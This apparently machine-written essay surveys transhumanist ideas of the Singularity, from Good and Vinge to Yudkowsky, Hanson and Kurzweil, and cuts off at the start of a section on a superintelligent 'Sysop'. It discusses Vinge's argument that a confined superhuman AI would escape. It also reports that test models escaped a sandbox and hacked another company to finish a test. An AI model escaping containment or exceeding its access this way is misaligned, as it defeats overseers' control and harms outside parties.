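# The Singularity in transhumanist thought: liberty and risk in a post-Singularity civilisation

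## What did early writers mean by the Singularity?

The Singularity is the point at which minds smarter than humans begin to drive change, so that earlier models of the future fail. The idea goes back to remarks by mathematicians in the 1950s and 1960s. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, named the idea and gave it its best-known form between 1983 and 1993. A small community of technology enthusiasts then argued for more than a decade about what sort of society could follow, and in particular whether anyone would rule it and how much control individuals would keep over their own lives.

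Most of that community were transhumanists. Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to exceed human biological limits, for instance by living far longer or by becoming uploads, human minds running on computers instead of brains. A posthuman is a being whose capacities go far beyond those of any present human. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, but most of the movement's debate came from a branch that formed in Southern California in the late 1980s around the philosopher Max More, who co-founded the magazine *Extropy* in 1988. Its followers, who called themselves extropians, were largely libertarian, and some of them drew up schemes of private law to replace the state. From 1991 they had a mailing list, where the economist Robin Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the self-taught AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky tried out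 ideas they later published. In 2001 Yudkowsky started a second list, SL4, named after "Shock Level 4", the top level of a scale he had devised for how startling a technology a person can discuss calmly. The Singularity was at that level, so people joined SL4 to argue about the details and mostly took the possibility for granted.

### Von Neumann's remark and Good's argument

The word first appears in this sense in *John von Neumann*, Ulam's (1958) obituary of his friend, one of the century's leading mathematicians. Ulam recalled a conversation between them about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally. For example, 1/x grows without limit as a positive x approaches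 zero, and has no value at zero.

Later writers have relied heavily on this sentence. It appears among anecdotes about von Neumann's character, just after a worry that humanity might lose interest in science, and it does not mention thinking machines or give a date. Ulam did not record which of the two men came up with the phrase. He also wrote that his friend had guessed the political events leading to the Second World War remarkably well, but had then wrongly expected another calamity almost immediately after it.

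The machines came from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. In an IBM lecture, Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, predicted an "explosion" once a machine was good enough to design a better one. People would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines, and the result would be either a utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the matter. The version everyone cites is six years younger. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argued in steps that one can set out as follows:

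1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than humans can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.
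5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention humans need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Given the definition, the first three steps are hard to dispute. The fourth, which Good thought would follow "unquestionably", is open to doubt. A better machine might be only slightly better, and each further improvement might be harder to find than the last. Suppose that every improvement makes possible, on average, *k* further improvements of the same size. If *k* is below 1, the total levels off at 1/(1 − *k*) improvements, counting the first. With *k* at one half, that total is two. If *k* stays above 1, growth continues until it meets some physical limit. Good's premises don't fix the value of *k*. Yudkowsky later made this the central question in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, where he asked what returns a mind gets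 when it reinvests its intelligence in becoming more intelligent. The paper's last chapter describes this as an open problem.

Good's argument also assumes that somebody will build the first such machine, which the definition cannot establish. He thought it more likely than not that this would happen in the twentieth century, and was wrong. His guess about the method has held up much better. He expected that the first ultraintelligent machine would most likely incorporate "vast artificial neural circuitry", and that other machines would make its successors, on principles he did not try to guess. The paper was not a warning, since its opening sentence makes the survival of humanity depend on building such a machine early. It mentions the problem of control only in a subordinate clause, although in 1959 Good had said the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".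 flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, a blog post that reproduces the key passage at length, includes Good's remark, usually omitted from quotations, that it was curious how seldom people made this point outside science fiction.

### Vinge's Singularity

The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge took up the idea. He taught mathematics at San Diego State University until 2000, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*, and had been publishing stories since 1965. In January 1983 the magazine *Omni* ran a short opinion column by Vinge, arguing that once humans create intelligences greater than their own, history will reach a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. Vinge, in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, lists the column as "My first in-print fling at the Singularity", and Danaylov (2012), in *When Vernor Vinge Coined the Technological Singularity*, credits it with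 the first use of the term in its modern technological sense.

Vinge (1993) made the full argument ten years later in *Technological Singularity*, presented at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He began by distinguishing his idea from earlier ones. He thought von Neumann had in mind ordinary progress, which would bring only a glut of technical riches. For Vinge, superhuman intelligence was the essence of the Singularity. Good had foreseen a runaway increase in machine intelligence but, in Vinge's view, had not pursued its most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would not be anyone's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

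Vinge listed four ways in which superhuman minds might arise:

- Engineers build computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people.
- A large computer network, together with its users, wakes up as a single superhuman entity.
- The interface between people and computers becomes so close that the users themselves count as superhuman.
- Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

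He was confident partly because there were several routes, so if one failed, the others would remain open. He called the work on networks and interfaces Intelligence Amplification, and thought it was very likely an easier route than pure AI because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. That guess looks wrong in 2026, when the most capable systems are trained models and brain interfaces play almost no part in them.

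He had also hoped that amplification would be the safer route, but he gave up that hope by the end of the essay. Amplifying individuals creates "a rather sinister elite", people with superhuman abilities and the competitive instincts of an animal that evolved by fighting. A mind built from scratch might be kinder. This conclusion is awkward for anyone interested in liberty after the Singularity, because amplification is the route on which at least some humans would stay in charge.

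Vinge expected progress to speed up sharply whichever route came first, and he explained why with an analogy. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection allows. Humans can simulate what-ifs in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations at far higher speeds would be roughly as different from us as we are from other animals.

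#### Weak and strong superhumanity

A mind can exceed ours in two ways. *Weak superhumanity* is a human-like mind running faster. At a million times human speed, it would live through a subjective year about every 32 seconds. *Strong superhumanity* is a better kind of mind, which no increase in speed will produce. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind, enormously speeded up, would reach a single human insight even after "a thousand years of doggy living".

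The two kinds suggest very different societies. Fast human-like minds would still be separate persons with their own interests, and they could conceivably hold property or sign contracts. Vinge expected strongly superhuman minds to exchange thoughts at bandwidths far beyond speech, to copy and merge parts of themselves, and to expand or shrink their self-awareness to suit the problem. He wrote that our frame of good and evil rests on "isolated, immutable minds" with only narrow links between them. A legal order that protects each individual's choices also largely depends on such minds. Vinge complained that most speculation about superintelligence (a mind far more capable than any human in almost every field) tacitly assumed the weak kind, and the complaint applies to a fair amount of what the extropians later wrote.

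#### Why he thought nobody could stop it or contain it

Vinge argued that every advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that a government which forbids it merely ensures that someone else gets it first. "If the technological Singularity can happen, it will," he wrote. His argument assumes that rivals cannot reach an agreement and check that everyone keeps it. Vinge did not defend this assumption, and it remains in dispute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), thinks time is running out but insists that the laboratories could still choose to stop, or that others could stop them.

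Eric Drexler, the theorist of nanotechnology, had argued that people could confine superhuman devices and examine their results safely. Vinge disagreed. He asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house with only a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that the prisoner would find a way out over years of the prisoner's own time. This prisoner is only weakly superhuman, so a strongly superhuman mind should find escape easier still.

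Speed alone would not free a confined AI, but Vinge's example is persuasive because the masters want answers and so have to leave some channel open. Recent experience partly supports him. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped a sandboxed environment, reached the open internet and hacked into another company, Hugging Face, in search of material that would help them complete the test (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, 2026). One escape does not prove that confinement must always fail, but these models had nothing like a millionfold advantage over the people watching them.

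The remaining option was to build rules into the machine's own mind. Vinge thought that any rules strict enough to work would make the machine clearly less able than one without them, and that competition would then favour the dangerous version. This may be the weakest of the three arguments, since Vinge treated safety as a restraint on a mind that would otherwise do harm. Yudkowsky later rejected that view in his programme of Friendly AI, meaning AI built to benefit people and not harm them. A mind that wants to help people loses no ability by lacking the wish to hurt them, though this leaves open whether anyone knows how to build one.

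Even if nobody could prevent or confine the Singularity, people could perhaps still influence how it began. Vinge compared it to an avalanche, which small things can trigger. He thought humans were free to set the initial conditions, even if nobody could be sure which nudge was right.

### Three meanings of one word

By the 2000s, people were using "Singularity" for several claims that were hard to reconcile. Yudkowsky sorted them into three schools in a 2007 essay, and his division is still the most useful.

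**Steady acceleration.** The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the term famous with *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005. He argued that information technology improves exponentially because each generation of tools helps to build the next, so people who extrapolate in straight lines underestimate future progress. He forecast human-level AI by 2029 and the Singularity by 2045, and repeated both dates in 2024. Kahn (2026) notes in *Welcome to the singularity* that Kurzweil also added to Vinge's idea the prediction that humans would merge with their computers, through nanotechnology and brain interfaces, and leave their biological limits behind.

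An exponential curve has no mathematical singularity, because it doubles at regular intervals and no point on it is special. The year 2045 is just when Kurzweil expects machine intelligence to be vastly greater than ours. In his account, the society that follows is continuous with the present one. It still includes people, though much enhanced, and existing institutions have a little time to adapt. The political questions are familiar ones, chiefly who gets the enhancements and what happens to those who fall behind or decline them.

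For Vinge, the Singularity is a horizon past which prediction fails, because one would have to be as clever as the new minds to know what they will do. He had met the problem as a writer of hard science fiction, where authors who tried to extrapolate honestly kept running into "an opaque wall across the future". Taken strictly, this meaning implies nothing about the society that follows and casts doubt on any description of it. Vinge did not take it quite that strictly, since he had much to say about bandwidth and merging egos.

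Yudkowsky used the term to mean an **intelligence explosion**, the process Good described in which a machine designs a better machine, which designs a better one still. This could begin in a single laboratory, without any general speeding-up of technology beforehand. If it runs fast enough, the first system to enter it will outclass every rival before any can catch up, and the whole civilisation will then depend on that system's goals. Institutions would matter much less than those goals, which is why people who held this view worried so much about who would write them.

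Some of these meanings also conflict. If a trend line can predict the 2040s, those years are not beyond a horizon where prediction fails, and a real intelligence explosion would break the trend. The horizon and the explosion are compatible, since Vinge used Good's runaway as the cause of his horizon. Even careful writers blur the terms. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, introduces "the Singularity" as just a later name for Good's explosion and cites both Vinge and Kurzweil for it.

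The announcements of 2026 also shift between these meanings. Kahn collected statements that the Singularity had begun from Elon Musk, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and the founders of the payments company Stripe, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind spoke only of its "foothills". According to ABC News, Altman meant that AI can now improve itself, which is close to Good's meaning. Stripe's founders cited a surge in new companies and in their revenue, which fits Kurzweil's better. *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026) printed a lecture to the International Monetary Fund by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. Clark quoted Vinge's line about discarding our models but then forecast the effects on science and the world economy, so he cited Vinge while describing acceleration. All of these speakers run technology companies, most of them AI companies, and have an interest in the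 claim.

### Vinge's dates and the forecasts of 2026

Vinge gave calendar dates for his prediction because a friend had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent thirty years promising results within thirty years. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. If it never came, he wrote, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work needed for further improvement, and the world would settle into a comfortable golden age without progress.

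The best evidence on automated design work comes from METR, an independent organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, interviewing researchers and examining internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the speed-up was 1.9 times on the main benchmark index (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and that METR guessed perhaps 80% of the current speed-up was due to AI.

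The estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, that it drops to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included, and that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. Clark's lecture gives another reason to treat such numbers with caution. He said that Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years. The pace of progress has evidently not risen by the same factor.

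Even so, this is roughly what the early stage of Good's process would look like, with humans still directing the work. The value of *k* remains unknown, because one doubling in speed is not enough to tell whether the next will take more or less time. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculated that if the acceleration compounds, what she calls a "naive" extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the coming year, though this does not show that none exists.

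Forecasting panels expect much slower progress. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked when most of its panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The definition required a system that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the valuable tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. Assuming it happens, the median expert gave a median date of 2050 and a 25% chance of it happening by 2039. Superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting contests, gave a median date of 2047. This milestone is arguably lower than Vinge's, since a system could reach it without exceeding the best humans at anything, yet the panel still put it about twenty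 years after his deadline.

Vinge's essay opens by comparing the coming change to the rise of human life on Earth, and another question in the survey comes closer to that idea. It used a ten-point scale of technological impact, with electricity at 8 and the rise of humans at 10. Experts gave AI an 11% chance of reaching level 10 by 2040, and superforecasters gave it 8.5%.

The panel may be too cautious. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on the same panel, found that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. These are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize. Within a year, Clark listed one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations, among the problems for which people had used AI to propose solutions. In the 2026 survey, the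 panel's median forecasts for the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year were between three and four hours. A model reached three hours and six minutes before the survey closed.

The survey also predates METR's work at Anthropic. Together, the two make Vinge's window look more plausible at the end of 2026 than the panel's median suggests, though a superhuman mind by 2030 still depends on an acceleration that began about a year ago continuing for several more years. It may also become harder to tell whether the acceleration is continuing. The newest evidence is METR's 20 November update on publicly available models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

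## Is there any basis for claims about life after the Singularity?

If Vinge's horizon is real, nearly everything transhumanists wrote about life beyond it is guesswork. If only a mind as clever as the new ones can know what they will do, and those minds will make the world, then nobody alive now can foresee that world.

In an essay on the three schools of Singularity thought, published by the research institute he co-founded, Yudkowsky distinguished a strong version of the unpredictability argument from a milder one (MIRI, 2007). In the milder version, minds better than ours will make the future far weirder than most science fiction. In the strong version, that future is "absolutely unpredictable". People easily shift from one to the other, but only the strong version would rule out any discussion of life after the Singularity.

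### What a weak chess player can predict

Chess is the usual test case, because computers have played it at a superhuman level since IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers couldn't predict its moves, and they had to give up that ability to build a program that played better than they did. They still knew that it would try to win, and a weak player facing it knows who will win. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, describes this as having less confidence about the actions and more about the outcome.

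The entry adds an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue. On every turn, you estimate the probability of each of Deep Blue's legal moves, and RandomBlue picks its move at random according to those probabilities. You are exactly as uncertain about RandomBlue's next move as about Deep Blue's, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and have a good chance against RandomBlue. An odd-looking move by Deep Blue suggests that you have missed something, while an odd-looking move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder. So you can forecast a result without being able to forecast the steps that lead to it.

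That is enough to refute the strong version as a general principle, but chess is a favourable case. The rules define winning, the programmers chose the engine's goal, and both sides start with equal pieces. An ordinary strong engine that starts without its queen can lose to a decent amateur, although programmers have since trained an engine specially for such handicaps. In a game as simple as noughts and crosses, people already know the best play, so no mind can do better.

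We can predict little from knowing that a superintelligence will get what it wants unless we also know what it wants, and after the Singularity nobody will tell us. Arbital offers a partial way round this. If we found a well-made alien machine, we could recognise its pipes and superconducting cables as good ways of moving material and energy, even if we had no idea what the machine was for. In the same way, we can expect a superintelligence to gather energy and materials, since these help with almost any goal. This prediction is not comforting, and for anyone worried about liberty, the new minds' goals are a more important uncertainty than their intelligence.

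### Forecasts, limits and proposals

People who describe life after the Singularity make three kinds of claim, often in the same paragraph: forecasts of what will happen; limits on what any mind could do, however clever, because of physics, logic or scarcity; and proposals for what people should build. The argument that the Singularity makes the future unpredictable weakens forecasts the most.

Even if the Singularity makes future technology hard to predict, known physics gives some basis for claims about its limits. Commenting on Vinge's idea in 1998, the physicist Michael Nielsen pointed out that relativity makes faster-than-light signalling very unlikely, since such signals could travel into the past. In 1982 physicists showed that quantum mechanics forbids a machine that copies unknown quantum states, using only facts available since the 1920s. So people can learn what future technology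 cannot do long before they know what it will look like. Vinge recalled suggesting that, after the Singularity, any goal a human could state and objectively check would be attainable. He granted that Nielsen had named clear goals that are unattainable.

Scarcity is a less certain limit. If nothing can travel faster than light, only a finite amount of matter and energy is within reach at any time. If two parties both want all of it, there must be some way to decide who gets what, such as property, bargaining or command. This isn't necessary if there is only one party, or if everyone's wants are small compared with the supply. Limits of this kind rule out some societies but don't determine which of the others will arise.

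Proposals about life after the Singularity need a different defence. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, remarked that twenty futurists asked what a perfectly friendly AI would do will give twenty answers, because each pictures a different machine in a different future. He therefore made his answer depend on the job people give the AI. Whether they ask it to run a city's traffic or to act as the "operating system" for all the matter in a solar system, it does whatever is friendly in that job. Facts can settle some of the remaining disagreements. In his example, two parties disagree about which side of the road cars should use, but both ultimately want fewer accidents, so a friendly AI picks the safer side.

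A proposal for such a machine depends on the forecast that a mind built to the design will keep following it as it grows more capable, but it is not a prediction that anyone will build one. Bostrom and Yudkowsky took opposite views of that forecast in 1998.

### Hanson's 1998 exchange

Hanson thought that conversations about the Singularity wandered too much to test anything, so he organised a more disciplined one. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* lists the 34 people he invited to comment, including Good, the physicist Freeman Dyson and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. Thirteen people commented, but none of those three did. Vinge answered them all, and for two weeks in September 1998 anyone could join the discussion on the extropians' mailing list. Vinge was used to audiences who doubted that a machine could ever match a human. Most of this group were willing to grant that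 it could, and the most common objection was to his claim that superhumans would be unknowable.

Hanson attacked an analogy that Vinge liked to use, in which we are to posthumans as goldfish are to us. He argued that goldfish fail to understand us because they cannot think abstractly at all. Humans have general language, logic and a fairly mature science of minds, so someone could explain even a much better mind to us. Groups of people also manage systems that no member fully understands. He thought the future would get gradually harder to predict the further ahead we look, as it always has, with no point beyond which we can know nothing. His own forecasts, which rest on the economics of uploads, depend on this. He also complained that the word "unknowable" had stopped many clever people from thinking past a certain point, and he asked Vinge to rebuke the fans who used it that way.

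Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, made the more modest point that a butterfly has no idea what a human is thinking, but its crude model of humans as large animals to avoid serves it well enough.

Bostrom objected to making unpredictability part of the definition. Doing so implies that nobody could know more than the little we know now about the world after the Singularity, and a person who believed this would have no reason to prefer one way of starting the Singularity over another. That conflicts with Vinge's advice to think about the initial conditions. Bostrom expected the new minds to have whatever values their makers gave them, barring a serious mistake, and enough power to make the world fit those values. He therefore thought the way to predict the outcome was to ask what the most influential people will value at the time. He called this view the track hypothesis, in which history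 enters one of a few tracks and follows it to the end. We might be able to predict a good deal of what happens even if we can't imagine how life there would feel.

Max More doubted that a superintelligence would transform society suddenly. He argued that it would need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people and firms, so its effects would spread gradually through existing institutions. He expected a surge rather than a Singularity. If he was right, forecasting past the event is only somewhat harder than forecasting ordinary economic change, and present-day laws and companies will shape what follows.

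Vinge softened his claim, restating it as the view that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable" than in the past, which sounds like a matter of degree. He admitted that he had no decisive argument against Hanson, and that a more level-headed picture had come to seem more plausible to him over the previous five or ten years. In this picture, the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a human, but it would draw on vast unconscious processing, like a person with extraordinarily good intuition. Vinge's intuition still favoured the strong claim, but he also wrote that if the transition is slow, speculating about superhumans is a matter of life and death. Such speculation would be pointless if nobody could learn anything about them.

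Hanson was disappointed to conclude that Vinge meant little more by "Singularity" than that big changes will come with superhumans. His complaint is fair, but Vinge's retreat to a weaker claim was useful. If life after the Singularity is hard to predict rather than impossible to predict, people can argue about it, provided they support each argument with its own evidence.

### Yudkowsky's sixteen reasons

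Yudkowsky, then a teenager, thought the critics had underrated how alien the inside of the Singularity would be. *Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998) described two barriers to understanding it, one of which is complexity. Another commentator, Damien Sullivan, had argued that a human with enough paper and time can follow any computation. Yudkowsky replied that some computations need a machine with at least a quintillion (10¹⁸) states, and that a person, whose brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, could not mentally represent what such a machine was doing as a whole, even while carrying out every step by hand.

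He called the other barrier simplicity. Most of human life depends on how things happened to turn out. Evolution gave us our drives, large-scale physics gave us bodies and objects, and dealings among rivals, the subject of game theory, gave us the social emotions and most of society. A superintelligence starting again from nothing would keep only what it would have invented anyway. He therefore proposed testing claims about life after the Singularity by asking whether you could explain your argument to an AI that has no human background to fill the gaps. Property, privacy and contract look less secure under this test, since each addresses problems among creatures with competing needs.

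He still thought that the way superintelligences treated humans might follow a few simple rules, because the basic questions about our fate seemed to have yes-or-no answers. Drawing partly on science fiction, he listed sixteen reasons why they might ignore us, interact with us only a little or preserve our world.

| Reason | What would happen | Yudkowsky's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage | Superintelligences escape our universe and leave it to us | Moderate probability |
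| Life is meaningless | They become certain that no goal has any value, and stop acting | Moderate probability |
| The Mortal/Singularity Compact | Under a cosmic bargain, they give the race that made them a quintillionth of their capacity | Low probability |
| The Archive | People upgrade, but earlier versions of them keep running | Low probability |
| The simulation | Our world is a simulation, and its makers may not permit a Singularity | Slightly plausible |
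| The Embrace of Tides | They prefer to live near neutron stars and black holes | Slightly plausible |
| Bottlenecks | Progress stalls at mildly superhuman minds | Slightly plausible |
| Synchronization | All humans upgrade slowly and together | Very slightly plausible |
| The Pause | Whoever first masters nanotechnology confiscates other advanced technology for a thousand years | Very slightly plausible |
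| Lost souls | They use our atoms, but we have immortal souls | Very slightly plausible |
| Conflicts between Powers | Rival superintelligences cancel out one another's interference | Very slightly plausible |
| Weird motivations | They keep arbitrary goals, perhaps ones that humans programmed | Very slightly plausible |
| The best of all worlds | Our world is already the ultimate good, so they leave it alone | Not plausible |
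| Zones of Thought | Superintelligent thought works only at the edge of the galaxy | Not plausible |
| Basic upper limit | Minds cannot get much better than ours | Not plausible |
| In silence and quiet | They adopt a principle of non-interference and help only those who ask | Not plausible |

The ratings are guesses, as he said himself, but their pattern is interesting. In the two cases he rated highest, humans keep their world because nobody powerful cares about it. He dismissed the one case in which a powerful mind holds back on principle. He argued that a mind with goals concerning humanity would remake the world to suit those goals, and that a mind without them would ignore humanity. He saw no way for a powerful mind to help only on request, except through something like the Compact. This argument seems hasty, because one way of caring about people is to care that they run their own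 lives.

He reduced the rest to three questions: whether superintelligences need our atoms, whether they value humans, and, if they do value us, whether they would upgrade us by force. If they need the atoms and do not value us, we die. If they value us, they either force us to become like them or let us live on as uploads "until we grow up". He said that, after full consideration, he did not have "the vaguest idea" which answers were right.

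He later changed his mind about the entry on weird motivations. In 1998 he believed that moral questions have true answers, and that a superintelligence would find them and abandon any arbitrary goals its makers had imposed. He gave an 85% chance that there is some level of intelligence beyond which this is certain to happen. In the same exchange, Bostrom called it a mistake to think that a sufficiently intelligent mind will revolt and take up a worthier purpose. He saw nothing implausible about a superintelligence that wants only to turn the universe into park benches.

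Most later writers on AI risk have sided with Bostrom. By 2001 Yudkowsky himself was designing an AI that was supposed to stay benevolent however much it improved itself, although he also hoped it would do the friendly thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what that was. Everyone who proposes institutions for a civilisation run by superintelligences needs something like Bostrom's answer, because the choice of goals hardly matters if such minds abandon the goals people give them.

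### A lower bound on change

In 2001 Yudkowsky also offered a way to discuss life after the Singularity without claiming to foresee it. On this view, known technology sets a lower bound on what would be possible, but no upper bound. If present science already allows molecular machinery or uploads, minds smarter than ours could achieve at least that much, and any further discoveries would only add to their options. Someone who describes a civilisation of uploads is therefore describing the least that would be possible.

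This fits the way he chose assumptions in *Creating Friendly AI*. Futurists call an assumption conservative when it involves little change. The designer of a safe AI should instead assume that the AI will become very powerful and that nobody can restrain it by force. Similarly, the engineer of a toll bridge plans for far heavier traffic than the accountant counts on.

The bound is weaker than it sounds. It concerns only what is possible, and a civilisation that could abolish ageing might still forbid or neglect doing so. "Known technology" also includes designs that nobody has built, such as the general-purpose molecular assembler, which was only a design in 2001 and still is. Nielsen's limits are themselves upper bounds, so "no upper bound" can only mean none beyond those set by physics and logic. For liberty, the bound gives a reason to think that somebody could copy a person without consent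 or watch everyone at once, but no reason to think that anything would stop them.

### If minds can merge

Vinge doubted whether good and evil would still apply to minds that copy and merge. He could raise this doubt without knowing what would happen after the Singularity, and it would remain even if someone could predict every event. Software can already be duplicated and split across machines, so the idea of minds that copy and merge is closer to a lower bound on what future minds could do than to a forecast.

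Vinge included a 1996 essay with his replies to Hanson's commentators. In it, he imagined a network of billions of nodes, many of them superhuman, that works like bacteria and business corporations. Bacteria trade genes across such a wide range of types that the boundaries between their species nearly vanish, and the solutions that losers found stay in circulation. Corporations compete, merge and break up, mostly without anyone dying. In Vinge's network, a very large mind would form to attack a hard problem and later break up into smaller souls, "perhaps of merely human size", for jobs that need more mobility. He thought this world need not be cruel, because the losers of a competition would go on taking part, but it frightened him because it undermines the persistent self.

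Liberty in the ordinary sense has to belong to somebody. If two uploads merge, sign a contract as one mind, and then split into four, it is not obvious which of the four is bound by the contract, or whose consent would have been enough to undo the merger. One person, one vote stops working once a voter can make a thousand copies of themselves before an election. The transhumanists' usual test was volition, meaning what an individual wills, but it gives no clear answer when one part of a mind asks someone to edit another part that objects.

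Vinge expected certain notions of ethics to survive, and he wondered whether rules could distinguish self from others by the bandwidth of the connection between them. Parts that share thoughts fast enough would count as one self. This might work for minds that have already joined, but it would protect others poorly, because a stronger mind could remove their rights just by widening the link. Company law is a slightly more encouraging model, since courts can trace debts through mergers and break-ups. But every company ultimately has human owners and creditors, whereas a mind that can merge and split may have only other such minds in those roles.

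The doubt about whether individual liberty still makes sense applies only to minds that merge or multiply. People who stay separate would still be persons in the old sense, with choices that others could respect or override, and so would anyone deciding whether to merge. The concept of individual liberty becomes harder to apply as a mind's boundary becomes less fixed.

### Is it a religion?

Many critics have considered these arguments beside the point because they see the whole vision as religious. In Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998), a character mocks the Singularity as the Rapture for nerds, a reference to some Christians' belief that God will lift the faithful into heaven. The phrase became popular. Some of Hanson's commentators also compared the idea to religion. Max More saw Christian apocalyptic hopes in it, and the novelist David Brin placed it in a long tradition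 of bright people looking for salvation outside ordinary society.

In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the religion scholar Robert Geraci found that the ideas of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec follow the pattern of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. In these, people feel alienated in a flawed world, expect a perfect one to replace it, and hope to enter it in purified bodies. In the modern version, evolution, rather than God, guarantees the result. Geraci also argued that such promises help bring prestige and money to robotics and AI.

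James Hughes, a sociologist and transhumanist, wrote a chapter on millennialism for the 2008 collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He thought that expecting a sudden, total transformation can move people to useful action, but also tempts them to become fatalistic or to trust a chosen few to save everyone. Dale Carrico, a teacher of rhetoric, was much harsher on his blog. He described superintelligence, superlongevity and superabundance as God's traditional attributes in technical language, and objected that these ideas distract from democratic struggles over who bears the burdens of real technologies.

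The most political version is *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres. Their acronym covers transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism and four related movements. They trace the bundle to twentieth-century eugenics and argue that it drives the race to build artificial general intelligence. The historical link is real, since Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was also president of Britain's Eugenics Society. Hughes had already answered an earlier form of the charge in 2023, saying that it resembled a conspiracy theory and ignored the movement's left-wing strands. The bundle also groups people who want to build superintelligence quickly with people who want to stop it.

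Yudkowsky replied impatiently, in the essay that MIRI published, that "geek religion" is what people come up with when they have read about the Singularity at third hand and missed all three of its actual theses. But he had given his critics plenty of material. In his own comment in the 1998 exchange, he called the decisive stage the "Techno-Rapture" and declared that his first allegiance was to the Singularity, not to humanity. Vinge sympathised strongly with that comment and distrusted it for the same reason. Yudkowsky had called the Singularity both good and nearly inevitable, and Vinge noted that this pairing has driven many successful ideologies, whether or not their claims were true. Vinge suspected that he himself had come to the subject hoping that logic and technology would meet some inner need.

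A belief can meet an inner need and still be true. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), also by Yudkowsky, argues that people should judge an argument by its own validity, and that a bad argument for a true conclusion is still bad. By this standard, critics should not reject a sound argument because of who made it, and believers should not excuse a weak one because they like its conclusion.

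Several critics attack the arguments themselves. Gebru and Torres contend that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, because it has no defined set of conditions in which it should work. This objection would hold even if transhumanism had no connection to eugenics. The philosopher David Thorstad defines the singularity as a discontinuity beyond which "our fate depends largely on how we interact with artificial agents". He disputes the growth that is supposed to lead there, partly because good ideas become harder to find and physical resources run short. In 1998, More took the idea's religious pull as a reason to examine it closely, and then questioned its assumptions about speed.

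Motives matter when a claim rests on somebody's judgement. If someone would have believed in a coming transformation whether or not it was likely, their confidence is not evidence for it. This objection applies to Yudkowsky's "moderate probability" that superintelligences will leave us the universe, which a reader must take largely on trust, but not to Nielsen's limits, because anyone can check the physics.

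## How would a single superintelligent guardian govern?

If a superintelligence keeps the goals it is given, its makers have to decide how it should use its power. The most detailed early answer is the Sysop Scenario, in which a Friendly AI acts as the operating system for all matter and blocks violations of rights. The name comes from "sysop", short for system operator, the person in charge of a shared computer or an online bulletin board. Yudkowsky defended the scenario on mailing lists in 2000 and set it out in *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001.

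### From takeover to government

The scenario runs roughly as follows:

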